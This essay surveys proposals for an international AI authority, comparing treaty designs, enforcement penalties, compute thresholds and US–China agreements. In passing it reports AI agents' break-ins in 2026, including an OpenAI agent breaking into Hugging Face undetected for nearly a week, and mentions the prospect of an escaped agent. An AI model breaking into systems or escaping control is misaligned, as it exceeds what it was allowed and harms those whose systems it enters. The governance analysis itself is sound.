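In April 2023 the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel called in The Economist for an international agency for AI. A month later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The authority they proposed would cover any project above a set level of ability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely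 they released a model. In June António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he favoured an agency modelled on the IAEA but added that only member states could create one.

An advisory body that Guterres appointed was more cautious. Its final report, in September 2024, said governments might need an agency with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious, but it did not recommend creating one.

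The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 revived the idea of an international AI authority. On 22 September, Canada, Germany, Norway, South Africa, Turkey and 15 other countries asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The institution would set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when AI crossed agreed levels of ability, but none of these tasks includes a penalty.

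Three weeks later, scientists called for a narrower body in an open letter. Reuters reported around 400 of them, and CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026) gives the number as 420. The body would set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually be public. Developers would at first keep such models off outside networks and accept independent oversight. These tasks involve less power than the headline of *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* suggests. A register could reveal failures like the one at Hugging Face, which California's law did not require OpenAI to report, but somebody else would have to punish a company that ignored the standards.

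### Five designs

The main proposals differ most in what happens after a violation.

| Design | Members | Main rule | Inspection | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | Not specified | Safety standards above a threshold | Inspections, audits and tests | The agency | Limits on releasing a model |
| Conditional treaty | States that join | Strict oversight above a computing threshold | Audits of models, security and management | A network of AI safety institutes | A pause in development |
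| Certification club | States that pass a review | National laws that meet common standards | Reviews of governments, not companies | A certifying organisation | Loss of AI trade and chips |
| Chip-based pause | A coalition led by the United States and China | No training above 10²⁴ calculations | Chip tracking and monitored data centres | A technical body, though any member may act | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
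| Technology Stability Board | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

Altman and his colleagues listed the agency's powers over developers but did not say who would act against a government. If OpenAI ignored an order to hold back a model, American officials would have to enforce the order. If they sided with the company, the agency could publish its findings. A board like the IAEA's could also refer the case to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. China could use its own veto to protect a Chinese developer.

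In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed starting with a US-led standards body that would check frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers, can put a broker out of business by expelling it, because American law requires firms that sell securities to the public to belong. If Congress made membership compulsory, an AI body could have similar power over Californian developers, but it would have none over a laboratory in Hangzhou or over the US government.

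### A pause that depends on test results

Under a conditional treaty, governments agree now on what they will do if AI becomes too dangerous. Sceptical governments may find such a treaty easier to sign because they expect that a pause in development will never come. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which developers above a computing threshold must undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

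The network would have to make that decision with poor tests. Britain's institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to a test's wording can greatly change how well a model does. They also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably can't help someone build a biological weapon, but one that passes might still be unable to guide a novice through the laboratory work. Righetti therefore wants tests that would persuade anyone, such as a controlled trial of whether novices with AI help could make such a weapon.

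Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted treaties of their own, would instead make developers prove that their models are safe. Their rule would stop development when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often will be, while Righetti's would let it continue. A government that signed a conditional treaty without settling which rule applies might have agreed to much more, or much less, than it thought.

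The institutes in the network are national bodies, so each would have to restrain its own country's companies while answering to a government that could overrule it. The Trump administration renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025, dropping the word "safety", and in 2026 it temporarily blocked the British institute's early access to American models. If the American or Chinese government rejected a pause, the other institutes could announce that the risk was unacceptable but could not stop the work.

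### Denying trade and chips to outsiders

In August 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. A country would qualify if its laws and regulators met international standards. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them specialised chips. The organisation could make these bans a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with uncertified countries would risk losing its certificate.

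After a violation, the organisation would withdraw the certificate and each member would have to apply the bans. If the United States broke the rules, Taiwan and the Netherlands could stop supplying it with chips and chipmaking machines. But their manufacturers depend on American software and parts, which Washington could withhold in return. China already has trouble buying the best chips, so a chip ban would add little pressure, though a ban on its AI-related exports could hurt it a great deal.

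One of Trager's models is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes a blacklist of countries that do not meet them. In 2023 the task force suspended Russia's membership over the invasion of Ukraine but did not blacklist Russia, although Ukraine asked it to. North Korea and Iran were already on the list. A club may find it easier to agree on penalties for states that few of its members trade with than for large economies.

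### A pause that any member may enforce

The strictest of the five designs comes from Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Their draft agreement, published in November 2025, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, which 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips could complete in about three days. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (two ordinary servers) in monitored data centres. The draft would also ban some research that makes training more efficient, because it would let a smaller group of chips, which is easier to hide, do the same work.

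The draft is unusually direct about how members may respond to a violation. Any member with credible evidence that a state or company is trying to build superintelligence may take "protective actions". Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. After that, it may sabotage computers, seize chips or use military force against AI hardware. The other members promise not to retaliate.

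If the United States broke the agreement, China could therefore claim a right to bomb a data centre in Texas. Other states might dispute that claim, because the UN Charter allows force without the Security Council's approval only in self-defence, and a training run would have to count as an attack. The larger problem is that both countries have nuclear weapons, unlike Ruritania, the imaginary country that Dean Acheson's group discussed in 1946.

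Other proposals would let some work above the limit continue in a single laboratory run jointly by governments. Scholefield and colleagues describe one plan that would give such a laboratory the sole right to train models using more than 10²³ calculations, and another that would set the threshold at 10²⁴. As under the Baruch Plan, inspectors who found this work anywhere else would not have to determine its purpose. The member governments would still have to decide who controlled the finished models.

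### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has been promoting a "technology stability" board to other leaders. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, he called the lack of global rules an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026). He had met Xi Jinping the day before, and the Canadian account of their talks reported an agreement to strengthen cooperation but named no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026). On 3 December his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

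The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 countries created it after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate banking rules. The United States and China belong to it. It makes decisions by consensus, its members review each other's progress, and its charter creates no legal obligations.

A technology board modelled on the Financial Stability Board might be acceptable to both the United States and China, and it could spread common standards among regulators who already wanted them. But if either country ignored a standard, the other members could only criticise that country. Solomon has spoken of setting up "regulation", which would need stronger powers than the Financial Stability Board has.

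### A treaty and a panel without penalties

The bodies that governments have created are weaker than most of these designs. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. China took no part in the negotiations.

Parties to the convention must make sure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address risks from other companies' AI but can choose how. The convention does not cover national defence or most research and development, and governments may exempt their national security work. These exclusions leave out much of what worries supporters of an AI authority.

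Each government has to set up its own oversight and report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. If two parties disagree about whether one has broken the convention, they negotiate. The convention provides no inspectors, fines or sanctions. If the United States ratified it and then violated it, another party could raise the matter at the conference, and American courts might act if Congress had turned the rule into domestic law.

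In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments. The panel's 40 experts summarise research but do not tell governments what to do. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. After the first dialogue, Finlay argued in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that a roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists. In November UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further and called for a global framework with independent oversight, in which countries exposed to the technology would have a say, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

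Neither the panel nor the dialogue can investigate a developer. The panel could still help a later authority, because governments that accept the same account of the risks have one less disagreement to resolve.

### The US–China channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries warn each other about serious AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed to the warning channel in Washington that week, along with a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) give closely matching accounts. The governments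 also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements do not explain who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. After Chernobyl, by contrast, governments wrote a convention on nuclear accidents in five months. It requires a state to report any accident whose radiation might cross a border and affect another country's safety, and lists the facts the state must give, including the time, place and likely cause.

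An AI channel also depends on developers noticing their own accidents. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face, American officials could not have warned Beijing until the company realised what had happened, which took nearly a week.

The channel may still prevent a dangerous mistake, such as treating an escaped agent as a deliberate attack. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit produced no formal AI agreement but sees value in regular contact before a crisis. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. Shared methods would help a future inspectorate, since both governments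 would have to trust its tests.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had also agreed on human control of military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways in the same interview. He said humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing a target. He also said no "major military operation" may start without a human, which might not cover the drone's choice. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

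In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both promises would be very hard to verify, because an observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target. If one side broke the 2026 agreement, the other could only protest or abandon it too.

### What the main powers want

On 22 September, the same day the 20 countries called for a new institution, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He has also said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve the American lead. Yet his government set up the channel with China the same week. It seems willing to make limited deals with its main rival while opposing any body that could make rules for the United States. Bessent argues that competition does not affect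 the agreement on human control, and that keeping American laboratories ahead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

China speaks more favourably of global institutions. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to host in Shanghai. The proposal emphasises coordinating rules and sharing the technology with poorer countries. But Chatham House doubts that Beijing could accept inspections of Chinese laboratories.

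EU officials want international rules, but the EU already has one of the strongest AI laws. Four days before the scientists published their letter, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI. Germany, Ireland and Finland seem less sure, since they signed the statement at the UN.

The 20 countries may therefore have to begin without either of the most important powers. They could still agree on standards and buy AI only from companies that meet them, which would put some pressure on developers that want customers in those countries.

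### Does the nuclear model fit?

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House argued in June 2023 that the nuclear model would not work for AI. Supporters reply that the IAEA has shown that rival states can trust the same inspectors. Its record partly supports this, since inspectors were right about Iraq in 2003 and few governments disputed their measurements in Iran. But the IAEA earned that trust over decades by measuring materials whose physics was well understood, while an AI agency would begin with tests that specialists call immature.

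Supporters also hope to attract members by sharing AI's benefits, as the IAEA does by helping countries with nuclear power, medicine and farming. This could appeal to countries that lack computing power, though they can already download capable models for free. Benefits do little to keep a government that wants something else more. North Korea, for example, left the IAEA soon after losing most of its technical aid.

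Critics say AI has no equivalent of the NPT bargain, which let the five nuclear powers keep their weapons. An AI authority would have to restrain the most powerful states first, because most of the leading developers are based in them. This objection is stronger against a copy of the IAEA than against arms control in general, because Washington and Moscow limited their own missiles when each wanted the other to do the same. An agreement between the United States and China could follow that example, with a separate offer of chips or computing power to countries that accept inspection.

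Critics also point out that nuclear explosives are clearly forbidden to most states, whereas the same AI model can help a chemist find a medicine or a poison. Negotiators could instead ban training above a certain size, but the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their first limit at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ calculations. On 10,000 H100 chips, the lowest limit takes about four minutes to reach and the highest about 29 days. Miotti and Wasil suggest a yearly meeting in Geneva to review the limit as training becomes more efficient. But nuclear rules are also unclear in places. The NPT sets no limit on uranium enrichment, and governments still disagree about what Iran meant to do with the uranium it enriched to 60%.

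The last objection is that companies, not a few governments, build AI. At present this is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because private companies also run many nuclear plants, and the IAEA inspects them under agreements with their governments. There are also far fewer frontier developers than sites the IAEA already inspects. But as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model, more companies will be able to train one, and many of them may be in countries that never joined an international AI agreement.
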